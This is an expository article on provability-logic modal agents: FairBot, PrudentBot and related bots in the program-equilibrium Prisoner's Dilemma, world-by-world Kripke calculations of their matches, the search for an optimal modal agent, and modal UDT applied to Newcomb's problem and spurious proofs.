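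Any two agents, modal or not, have some outcome, because every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false. For modal agents, the theorems show that the outcome depends only on the formulas and can be calculated. Neither is true of agents in general. Barasz and colleagues point out that an agent could cooperate exactly when a certain theory stronger than every PA+n is consistent, and then no PA+n could prove or disprove that it cooperates.

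### Modal agents respond only to behaviour

Two agents are *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move against it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents.

Suppose that Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent and that a modal agent X has the formula φ and the list X₁, …, Xₙ. Then PA proves

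> [X(Y) = C] ↔ φ([Y(X) = C], [Y(X₁) = C], …, [Y(Xₙ) = C])

and

> [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(X₁) = C], …, [Z(Xₙ) = C]).

Because Y and Z are equivalent, PA proves that each sentence substituted into φ on the first line is equivalent to its counterpart on the second. If PA proves A ↔ B, then by necessitation and distribution it also proves □A ↔ □B, so B can replace A even inside a box. The two right-hand sides are therefore equivalent, and PA proves that X makes the same move against Y and Z.

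CliqueBot fails this test, so it is not a modal agent. A second program could store CliqueBot's text as data and cooperate only if its opponent's text matches. This program would make the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent, but its text would be different. CliqueBot would therefore defect against it, even though CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

An agent's "behaviour" includes what PA can prove about it as well as the moves it makes. An agent with the formula □⊥ cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, so it always defects, just as DefectBot does. Yet a modal agent can treat the two differently. The agent with the formula □¬p cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, so it cooperates with DefectBot. It defects against the □⊥ agent, because PA cannot prove that this agent defects without proving its own consistency.

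### Computing a match world by world

Solving the equations symbolically is laborious, and Kripke models give the answer more easily. In propositional logic, each row of a truth table shows whether a formula holds under one assignment of truth values. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains that in modal logic a Kripke model plays the part of a row. The model has several "worlds", each with its own truth values, and a rule about which worlds are visible from which. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world visible from it.

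In models of GL, no world sees itself. If one did, □A would imply A there, and GL cannot have that principle. Visibility is also transitive, so a world sees every world visible from the ones it sees.

These models can branch, but a single line of worlds is enough for computing a match. The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each has access to all those with lower numbers. Branches make no difference because the solution to a match is a closed formula, one without variables. Whether such a formula is true at a world depends only on the most steps down one can take from that world, which is the world's number.

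World 0 sees no other world, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. At any higher world □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. More generally, a boxed formula starts out true, stays true until the formula inside the box fails at some world, and is false at every world after that. This gives a method that needs only pencil and paper:

1. Write out the rule for each move in the match and in its side matches.
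2. At world 0, mark every boxed formula as true, and use the rules to work out the moves.
3. At each later world, mark a boxed formula as true if both it and the formula inside the box were true at the previous world. Otherwise mark it as false. Then work out the moves again.
4. Stop when no boxed formula has changed from one world to the next. The moves at that point are the true outcome.

The rules always give a definite answer at step 3 because the agents are fully modalized, so their moves at a world depend only on boxed formulas, which in turn depend only on lower worlds. This is also an informal reason why solutions are unique. The procedure must stop because each boxed formula changes truth value at most once. With ten boxed formulas, the moves settle by world 10 at the latest.

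The final value gives the true outcome because it corresponds to the model in which PA, PA+1 and so on are all consistent. Barasz and colleagues describe the true outcome this way in their announcement of the result. World 0 describes how things would stand if PA were inconsistent. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and each further world adds one more consistent theory. In reality all these theories are consistent, so no numbered world is accurate.

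A more precise justification is that PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at world n and every higher world. So if an agent cooperates at every world from n onwards, PA+n proves that it cooperates. Since PA+n proves only truths, the agent does cooperate. The same reasoning applies to defection. A table of worlds therefore shows both what an agent does and how strong a theory is needed to prove it.

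### FairBot's matches

For two FairBots, let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The rules are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. At world 0 both boxed formulas are true, so both agents cooperate. At world 1 the boxed formulas are still true because A and B were true at world 0. The calculation ends here because no values have changed.

Against DefectBot, FairBot's rule becomes [FB(DB) = C] ↔ □⊥, because "DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to ⊥. So FairBot cooperates at world 0 and defects from world 1 onward.

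| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot₁ against FairBot₂ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot₂ against FairBot₁ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |

Two FairBots cooperate at every world, including world 0, so PA itself proves their cooperation. The result is mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection because every boxed formula is true at world 0, which makes both FairBots cooperate there. At each later world, they cooperate again because both have cooperated at all earlier worlds.

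FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 because an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot defects at every world from 1 onwards, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, but PA does not.

### PrudentBot against FairBot

PrudentBot's DefectBot check depends on how FairBot plays DefectBot, so the table for this match begins with that side match. PrudentBot's rule is

> [PB(FB) = C] ↔ □[FB(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [FB(DB) = D]).

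The last three rows replace PrudentBot with "PA-only PrudentBot", whose DefectBot check uses PA instead of PA+1. Its rule has □[FB(DB) = D] after the ∧. In the table, T stands for true and F for false.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | T | F | F | F |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| ¬□⊥ → [FB(DB) = D] | T | T | T | T |
| DefectBot check in PA+1 | T | T | T | T |
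| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot check in PA | T | F | F | F |
| **PA-only PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **FairBot against PA-only PrudentBot** | C | C | D | D |

At world 0, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the sentence "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false there. Every later world sees world 0, so the PA version of the check is false at all of them, and PA-only PrudentBot defects from world 1 on. FairBot still cooperates at world 1, which sees only world 0, but it defects from world 2 on, because those worlds also see PrudentBot's defection at world 1. Each program gets 0 points instead of 2.

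The condition ¬□⊥ in the standard rule fixes this. It is false at world 0, so the implication is true there whatever FairBot does, and the check depends only on worlds where PA is consistent. FairBot then passes the check at every world, and the two rules reduce to those of a pair of FairBots.

The same table applies to PrudentBot against itself, because PrudentBot's move against DefectBot is C at world 0 and D afterwards, like FairBot's. A second PrudentBot therefore passes the check too.

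A check in PA+n ignores the first n worlds, so a check in PA+2 would ignore worlds 0 and 1. The standard PrudentBot fails to cooperate with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 because that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, and PrudentBot's check ignores only world 0.

### PrudentBot against CooperateBot

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot's cooperation check always succeeds. The implication in the DefectBot check becomes ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥.

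| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation check | T | T | T | T |
| ¬□⊥ → [CB(DB) = D] | T | F | F | F |
| DefectBot check in PA+1 | T | T | F | F |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |

The implication first fails at world 1, so the box around it fails from world 2 onward. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onward, which means it does defect against CooperateBot. The symbolic solution is [PB(CB) = C] ↔ □□⊥, meaning that PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 is inconsistent.

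The table also shows that PA+1 cannot prove the defection, because PrudentBot still cooperates at world 1. PA+2 proves it, as LaVictoire and colleagues state without working through the steps.

### Why PrudentBot has to mention DefectBot

PrudentBot refers to a third program, and Barasz and colleagues admit that referring to simpler agents feels "a bit clunky". They ask whether a cleverly designed agent of rank 0 could do as well, and prove that it could not, because any rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

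Let X be a rank-0 agent with the formula φ(p), where p stands for "the opponent cooperates with X".

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves [X(CB) = C] ↔ φ(⊤).
2. By FairBot's definition, PA proves [X(FB) = C] ↔ φ(□[X(FB) = C]).
3. If FairBot does cooperate with X, then PA ⊢ [X(FB) = C], and by necessitation PA ⊢ □[X(FB) = C]. PA therefore proves that □[X(FB) = C] is equivalent to ⊤.
4. Substituting ⊤ into line 2 gives [X(FB) = C] ↔ φ(⊤), which by line 1 is equivalent to [X(CB) = C].
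5. PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

A rank-0 agent's decision depends only on how its opponent plays against it, so it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot once PA proves that FairBot cooperates. The two differ in how they treat DefectBot, but an agent can take that into account only if its formula mentions DefectBot or some other third party. PrudentBot distinguishes them with just one such reference.

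The theorem depends on the cooperation being mutual. The rank-0 agent with the formula ¬□p cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation PA proves easily, and yet it cooperates with FairBot:

| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ¬□p against FairBot | D | D | C | C |
| FairBot against agent ¬□p | C | D | D | D |

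The agent cooperates, but FairBot defects, so the agent gets −1. FairBot searches for proofs in PA, and only PA+2 can prove that the agent cooperates.

In its worked example of the same match, Arbital derives the correct formula for the agent's move, which simplifies to ¬□□⊥, but then mistakenly calls it false. The formula is true because it states that PA+1 is consistent, and it matches the first row of the table. Arbital's conclusion that FairBot defects is still right.

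### Software and machine-checked proofs

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make by hand, but the calculation is mechanical, so a computer can do it. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, built a Haskell program that computes two modal agents' moves from their formulas without searching for proofs. They used it to check the paper's results.

Computing a match is easier than deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula, because the formula that solves a match is closed and can be evaluated on one line of worlds. *A primer on provability logic* notes that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The primer reports that the program was efficient enough to verify the paper's examples.

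A program like this gives the outcome for one pair of agents at a time. General claims, such as the theorem that modal agents respond only to behaviour, still require proofs, which a proof assistant such as Lean can check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel, a small central program, verifies each step. Duclaux and colleagues describe a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns, *Formalized Agent Foundations*, whose ModalAgents component formalises the agents of the 2014 paper. Like the original theory, this component places no limit on the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues' own Lean code and the separate project in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* instead cover programs that search only for proofs up to a given length.

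## Is there a best modal agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma?

PrudentBot outscored FairBot against the four programs compared so far, but no program is best in the sense of doing at least as well as every rival against every opponent. For any program X, let Y be the program that defects if its opponent's text is X's and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 0 against Y, while a DefectBot whose text differs from X's gets 3. As Barasz and colleagues note, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code.

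They compare this with earlier results on games between Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs. Luca Anderlini showed in 1990 that no Turing machine always plays the best reply to its opponent's choice. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that an algorithm can play rationally if its games and opponents come from a suitably restricted domain, but each domain needs its own algorithm. The obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma is different from Anderlini's. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so DefectBot always plays the best reply, but the opponent's move can depend on which program it faces.

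Y reads its opponent's text, so it isn't a modal agent. Canning's result therefore leaves open whether there is a best modal agent when the opponents are also modal agents.

### TrollBot and UnfairBot

A modal agent can punish a program for what it does, but not for being a particular program. Barasz and colleagues point out that if two modal agents X and Z make different moves against the same modal agent W, some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Z.

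Suppose that X cooperates with W and Z defects against W. The match between X and W settles after finitely many worlds, so some theory PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. An agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will then cooperate with X. It will defect against Z, because PA+n proves only truths. If instead X defects against W and Z cooperates, an agent that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent defects against W will also cooperate with X and defect against Z.

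No program does best against both DefectBot and TrollBot, so there is no best program. TrollBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. A program that does best against DefectBot defects and gets 0. PA then has no proof that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects and the program gets at most 0 against it too. The agent with the formula □¬p, which cooperates when PA proves that its opponent defects, gets 3 points against TrollBot. It cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it, and it defects against TrollBot because PA has no proof that TrollBot defects.

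The □¬p agent is harder to dismiss than TrollBot. TrollBot penalises sensible play in a different match, whereas the □¬p agent considers only how its opponent plays against it. A commenter on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues named the agent UnfairBot and proved that no modal agent can get both it and FairBot to cooperate.

The proof uses world 0, where every boxed formula is true. A modal agent's move there depends only on its own formula, so it is the same against every opponent. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates, which requires cooperation at world 0. UnfairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent defects, which requires defection there. A program can get at most 2 from FairBot and 3 from UnfairBot, and no modal agent can get both, because it would have to both cooperate and defect at world 0. PrudentBot gets 2 from FairBot and 0 from UnfairBot,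 and DefectBot gets 0 and 3.

A program that reads its opponent's text can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. One such program, Picky, cooperates if its opponent's text is FairBot's and otherwise defects. FairBot and UnfairBot both cooperate with Picky because PA can prove that Picky cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot.

### JustBot

Picky can also exploit an agent that no modal agent can exploit. JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two make the same move against every opponent, but their texts differ because FairBot's rule refers to itself. Picky provably cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with Picky. Picky defects because JustBot's text is not FairBot's, and gets 3.

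A modal agent makes the same move against JustBot as against FairBot, because the two are behaviourally equivalent. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot, and so with JustBot too. The best reply to JustBot is to defect against it while cooperating with FairBot, which no modal agent can do.

This limitation means that no modal agent does as well as every possible program. An agent could still be the best *modal* agent, though, since every other modal agent has the same limitation.

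### WaitFairBot

Each modal agent's formula also mentions only finitely many theories in the tower above PA. WaitFairBot takes advantage of this. It has a parameter K, which can be any whole number from 0 up. Write □ᴷ⊥ for ⊥ with K boxes in front of it, so that □⁰⊥ is just ⊥. With WFB for WaitFairBot, the rule is

> [WFB(X) = C] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB) = C]).

The part after ∧ is FairBot's condition, with the search in PA+K instead of PA. The part before ∧ states that PA+K is consistent. This is true, but PA+K can't prove it. So even the fact that WaitFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot has no proof below PA+(K+1).

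When K is 0, the rule reduces to ¬□⊥ ∧ □[X(WFB) = C]. The table shows how this agent plays against the usual FairBot, then against one that searches for proofs in PA+1.

| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against WaitFairBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot against FairBot | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot in PA+1 against WaitFairBot | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot against FairBot in PA+1 | D | C | C | C |

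At world 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so WaitFairBot defects. FairBot therefore defects at world 1, WaitFairBot defects in response at world 2, and both end up with a payoff of 0. The FairBot in PA+1 ignores world 0, so it doesn't respond to that first defection, and both programs get 2.

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. WaitFairBot defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot does, because the first part of its rule is false at those worlds. An agent X that defects against DefectBot does so at every world from some world n onwards. If K is at least n, X also defects against WaitFairBot at world K, because the two opponents have played identically up to that point. At world K+1, WaitFairBot's boxed condition depends only on X's move at world K. Since X defected at world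 K, the condition is false at world K+1 and every later world, so WaitFairBot never cooperates.

The original proof sketch is meant to show that X also defects, but this isn't always true. For example, an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot will defect against DefectBot, but it cooperates with WaitFairBot and gets −1. The theorem still holds because the two agents don't both cooperate.

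For any K, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) gets a payoff of 2 against WaitFairBot. But the same FairBot fails to get 2 against a WaitFairBot with a larger K, so no single theory works for every K.

In the discussion of the announcement, LaVictoire objected to having an agent cooperate by default with opponents it can't predict, because this would reward people for writing unpredictable programs that then defect. LaVictoire also denied that agents with limited theories must defect against every more sophisticated opponent. For example, one elaborate variant of FairBot searches for proofs of cooperation and defection in ever stronger theories, but acts on the first proof it finds. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with it because it settles its move against them early in its search.

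### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

The argument for preferring PrudentBot to FairBot is that it gets an extra point against CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues consider the objection that cooperating with a trusting opponent is "a feature, not a bug". They reply that it is too tempting to think of these programs as people, and give a deliberately silly example.

Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Cooperating in return would mean going out and spreading the cold, which almost nobody would feel obliged to do. Many things "cooperate" in this sense without predicting anyone's behaviour, such as rocks that happen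 not to fall on us, and LaVictoire sees no reason to make concessions to them. In the 1980s, Binmore had similarly argued that rational players should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play.

The example works partly because we don't care what happens to viruses. The paper concedes that if you did care, your payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Likewise, if you want to reward CooperateBot out of kindness, the payoff table should already include how much you care about its payoff. A better reason to cooperate with CooperateBot is that other programs may respond to how you treat it.

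A commenter on the announcement described a series of programs that do this. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent's play against the level below and makes the same move. PrudentBot defects against level 0 and gets 3. Level 1 copies that defection, PrudentBot defects in return, and the same happens at every higher level. FairBot gets 2 at every level, so over levels 0 to 3 it gets 8 in total, while PrudentBot gets 3. The series resembles a repeated game against tit-for-tat, the strategy that copies its opponent's previous move.

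LaVictoire accepted the example but would still defect unless such copying programs were more common than CooperateBots. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is lower, because PrudentBot gains one point relative to FairBot for each CooperateBot it meets and loses two for each copying program. It therefore scores higher than FairBot only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as copying programs.

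Another commenter thought FairBot's generosity made it unstable in an evolving population. CooperateBots earn as much as FairBots in a population of the two, so mutation could gradually increase their numbers. A rare DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot, so it earns more than the average of 2 once CooperateBots make up more than two-thirds of the population. PrudentBots resist this better, because a CooperateBot among them gets −1 per match. The commenter replied that FairBots, which do as well as PrudentBots among PrudentBots, could first replace them, and CooperateBots could then spread. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, length-limited FairBots often coexisted with CooperateBots and cooperation lasted, but the simulations don't settle the question because new mutants never appeared.

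### Attempts to improve on PrudentBot

For a tournament, LaVictoire would prefer to enter the variant of PrudentBot with a stronger DefectBot check, run in PA+N for some large N. Strengthening the cooperation check as well helps against some opponents and hurts against others. A PrudentBot that uses PA+1 for cooperation and PA+2 for the DefectBot check scores 2 against WaitFairBot with K equal to 0, where the standard PrudentBot scores 0. But it no longer cooperates with the standard PrudentBot, because it fails that bot's DefectBot check, just as a FairBot that searches in PA+1 does.

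Other designs try to do without DefectBot. One proposal from the same discussion, called SameBot here, defects if PA is inconsistent, and otherwise cooperates exactly when PA proves that both players make the same move. It is unexploitable, defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copy. But it has rank 0, so it can't also achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. SameBot's proposer considered this a fault in FairBot, which defects against SameBot because SameBot would defect if PA were inconsistent. The proposer's reasoning was that defecting would be sensible in that case, since FairBot would cooperate with everyone.

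*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent, for which a reader suggested the name ExploitBot, that uses a weak proof system W and a strong one, S. It defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it cooperates if S proves this and defects if S does not. The design is meant to exploit opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove. Unlike PrudentBot, it does not check how they would treat DefectBot. The post argues that a real opponent might notice that it was facing a strange substitute and behave differently. Another reader replied that this problem does not arise in the formal model, where PrudentBot checks a different match.

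With PA as W and PA+1 as S, ExploitBot cooperates with its copy from world 1 onwards. The post also says that the design cooperates with some FairBots, but this is false whenever W includes PA. If a FairBot cooperates with ExploitBot, it must have found a proof, in whatever theory it uses, that ExploitBot cooperates. That proof is finite, so PA can prove that it exists and therefore that the FairBot cooperates. W includes PA, so it proves this too, and ExploitBot defects. A version with limited proof lengths might avoid this problem if W's search is too short to find the proof.

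The table gives each program's payoff against the four basic programs and its own copy, with PA and PA+1 as ExploitBot's two systems.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **SameBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **ExploitBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SameBot and ExploitBot do better than DefectBot only against their own copies. Both defect at world 0, and FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only with agents that cooperate there. Avoiding any mention of a third program therefore loses them 2 points against FairBot and 2 against PrudentBot.

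### The search for a criterion

Since no agent is best against everyone, a useful criterion would have to give less weight to some opponents. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect it to meet, and doubt that TrollBot or JustBot would arise naturally. They leave open whether anyone could make this reasoning precise.

Readers of the announcement suggested two ways to decide how much each opponent should count. One was to give more weight to programs with shorter code. But TrollBot's formula is a single boxed variable, much shorter than PrudentBot's, so TrollBot would get more weight. The other was to ignore programs that die out when successful programs multiply. This works better against TrollBot, which never outscores DefectBot in the matches considered here. TrollBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, where DefectBot gets 3, and both get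 0 from DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and copies of themselves. The best agent would still depend on which programs are in the population at the start.

No natural criterion has emerged since 2014. Neither Levine's September 2026 survey nor the paper by Duclaux and colleagues two months later reports one. This may be partly because interest moved elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* called the approach "increasingly deprecated" and preferred to study decision theory with logical inductors, algorithms that assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Provability logic did yield exact theorems on optimality, but they concern a single agent facing a decision problem, with no second program to reward or punish it.

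## How does provability logic express a decision theory?

In a decision problem, one agent chooses an action and the world returns an outcome. The outcome can depend on the agent's code as well as its action, as in Newcomb's problem. The world in that problem can be written as a program that runs the agent's code twice. The first run is the prediction, which determines whether the closed box holds 1,000,000 or nothing, and the second is the agent's actual choice. Both runs give the same result, so an agent that takes only the closed box, or "one-boxes", gets 1,000,000. An agent that takes both boxes, or "two-boxes", gets only the 1,000 in the other box.

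The world takes the place of the opponent in a match, except that it has no payoffs of its own. The agent can read the world's source code, which includes a copy of the agent's own code. If the agent ran the world's code, it would enter the same endless loop as two programs that simulate each other, so it looks for proofs instead, as FairBot does.

### From an oracle to modal formulas

The agents in this line of work are versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two ideas behind it. First, an agent should choose a policy, a rule for how to respond to each possible observation, instead of choosing an act after observing something. Second, it should think of its choice as the output of an algorithm, and that output is the same wherever the algorithm runs. Causal decision theory instead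 imagines changing the act while holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including any earlier prediction of the act. The agents below observe nothing before they choose, so only the second idea matters here.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) made this idea precise, using a basic design that Slepnev worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The agent consults the same kind of oracle as FairBot and follows three steps:

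1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves will follow if the agent takes it. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove from the world's code alone that one-boxing implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that two-boxing implies 1,000. If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. If it also proved that one-boxing implies a payoff of 42, for example, it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box, because the payoff can't be both 42 and 1,000,000. Step 1 would then make the agent one-box, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and one-boxes.

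Slepnev later replaced the programs with formulas. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, posted under the name cousin_it and under discussion by November 2014, begins with an agent that either acts or refrains. Let A mean "the agent acts" and O mean "the good outcome occurs". The agent's rule is

> A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies the good outcome. This rule is written A ↔ □(A → O), where A means that the agent acts, O means that the good outcome occurs, and □ means "PA proves". If the good outcome occurs exactly when the agent acts, then O ↔ A, and the rule becomes A ↔ □(A → A). The solution is ⊤, so the agent acts. If the good outcome occurs exactly when the agent refrains, then O ↔ ¬A, and the solution is □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction. This is false, so the agent refrains. The agent gets the good outcome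 in both cases.

Fallenstein replied that this made it possible to compare UDT and modal agents in the same framework, and then wrote a tutorial on the translation, *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015). The tutorial starts with a program that consults an oracle. Inspecting the source code gives an equivalence that PA can prove, such as the rule for A above. The fixed point theorem then supplies a closed formula that satisfies the same equivalence. Because the fixed point is unique, PA proves that this formula describes what the program does, so we can work out what it does without the oracle.

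### Universes, agents, problems and theories

Fallenstein extended this to any finite number of actions and outcomes. Each definition uses a sequence of formulas that is *provably mutually exclusive and exhaustive*, meaning GL proves that exactly one of them is true.

| Term | Formulas | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Modal universe** | U₁, …, Uₙ, all closed | Uⱼ means that the j-th best outcome occurs |
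| **Modal agent** | A₁, …, Aₘ, all closed | Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i |
| **Decision problem** | P₁(a₁, …, aₘ), …, Pₙ(a₁, …, aₘ) | A universe with gaps for an agent's actions |
| **Decision theory** | T₁(u₁, …, uₙ), …, Tₘ(u₁, …, uₙ), all fully modalized | An agent with gaps for a universe's outcomes |

"Modal agent" here means a record of what an agent does in one situation, which is narrower than its meaning in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot is a rule that can face many opponents, so its counterpart here is a decision theory.

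A decision theory must be fully modalized because an agent can only reason about the world that contains it. The world can run the agent and respond to what it actually does, so a decision problem need not be fully modalized. Its formulas may contain the variables a₁, …, aₘ outside boxes, and also inside them if the world contains a predictor that relies on proofs.

It is enough for one side to be fully modalized. To pair a decision theory T with a problem P, we substitute the problem's formulas for the variables in T. Those variables were all inside boxes, so every action variable in the result is inside a box too. The fixed point theorem then gives a sequence A such that GL proves

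> Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)) for every action i.

Setting each Uⱼ equal to Pⱼ(A) gives the outcomes. By the uniqueness theorem, any other solution is provably equivalent to this one, so each pairing of a theory and a problem has exactly one result. That guarantee would fail if both sides could refer to each other outside boxes, as it does when Mirror plays Contrary.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the decision theory that corresponds to this procedure:

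1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. As soon as PA proves that taking an action implies the outcome, take that action and stop.
4. If the search finds nothing, take a default action.

The procedure is fully modalized because it depends only on whether sentences of the form Aᵢ → Uⱼ are provable. It has no separate step like the first one in Slepnev's earlier agent.

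For Newcomb's problem, let A₁ mean that the agent one-boxes and A₂ that it two-boxes. The four conceivable payoffs are 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. The agent would get the highest only if it two-boxed after the predictor had predicted one-boxing, and the lowest only if it one-boxed after the predictor had predicted two-boxing. Neither can happen, because the predictor runs the agent's own code. The formulas for the four outcomes, in the same order, are therefore ⊥, A₁, A₂ and ⊥.

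Modal UDT first looks for a proof that one-boxing implies a payoff of 1,001,000. Since that payoff is impossible, such a proof would amount to a proof that the agent doesn't one-box. It then looks for a proof that two-boxing implies the same payoff. If it finds neither proof, it looks for a proof that one-boxing implies 1,000,000, which is easy to prove in PA. The table gives the result of each check world by world, as in the matches between agents.

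| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(A₁ → ⊥): one-boxing implies 1,001,000 | T | F | F | F |
| □(A₂ → ⊥): two-boxing implies 1,001,000 | T | T | F | F |
| □(A₁ → A₁): one-boxing implies 1,000,000 | T | T | T | T |
| **Action** | One-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| **Payoff** | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At world 0 every boxed formula is true, so the first check succeeds and the agent one-boxes. At world 1 that check fails because the agent one-boxed at world 0. The second check succeeds because the agent did not two-box at world 0, so the agent two-boxes. By world 2 the agent has taken each action at some lower world, so both checks for the impossible payoff fail. The agent then one-boxes because one-boxing implies 1,000,000, and it does the same at every later world. It therefore wins 1,000,000, although proving this takes PA+2.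 If the procedure tries two-boxing before one-boxing, the agent two-boxes at world 0 and one-boxes from world 1 onwards, so the payoff is the same.

The same table applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Two copies must make the same move, so payoffs of 3 and −1 are impossible, and cooperation gives 2 and defection gives 0. The formulas are identical with cooperation in place of one-boxing, so modal UDT cooperates.

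The result changes if the predictor uses proofs instead of running the agent. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. With one-boxing first in the order, the agent one-boxes at world 0, two-boxes at worlds 1 and 2, and one-boxes at world 3. From world 4 onwards, no action provably implies any outcome, so the agent takes its default action. It gets 1,000 if the default is two-boxing and 0 if it is one-boxing. Researchers extended Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program to run modal UDT and also found that the agent takes its default action. They had first reached a different answer on a whiteboard, and the program's output led them to the error in their proof.

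The agent does worse if two-boxing comes first. It then one-boxes and gets 0, whatever its default is, because "one-boxing implies 0" is the only implication from an action to an outcome that PA can prove. Modal UDT chooses an action that provably leads to the worst outcome over one whose outcome it can't prove.

### Spurious proofs

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If an agent will not take an action, then "if the agent takes this action, it gets 0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes this action, it gets a million." A proof that the agent won't take the action yields proofs of all these implications. They are called *spurious* because they have nothing to do with how the world responds to the action. An agent that relies on one may reject a good action, which makes the implication true.

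The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent gets 5 for taking one action and 10 for taking another. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how an agent can end up with 5. Suppose the agent looks for one provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher payoff. For the better action, it checks whether PA proves a payoff of 0 before it checks for 10. PA can then reason as follows:

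1. Taking the 5 implies a payoff of 5, and the agent finds a proof of this.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5. PA then also proves that it doesn't take the 10, and hence that taking the 10 implies a payoff of 0.
3. The agent finds this second implication before it looks for a payoff of 10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
4. So if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5.
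5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the 5.

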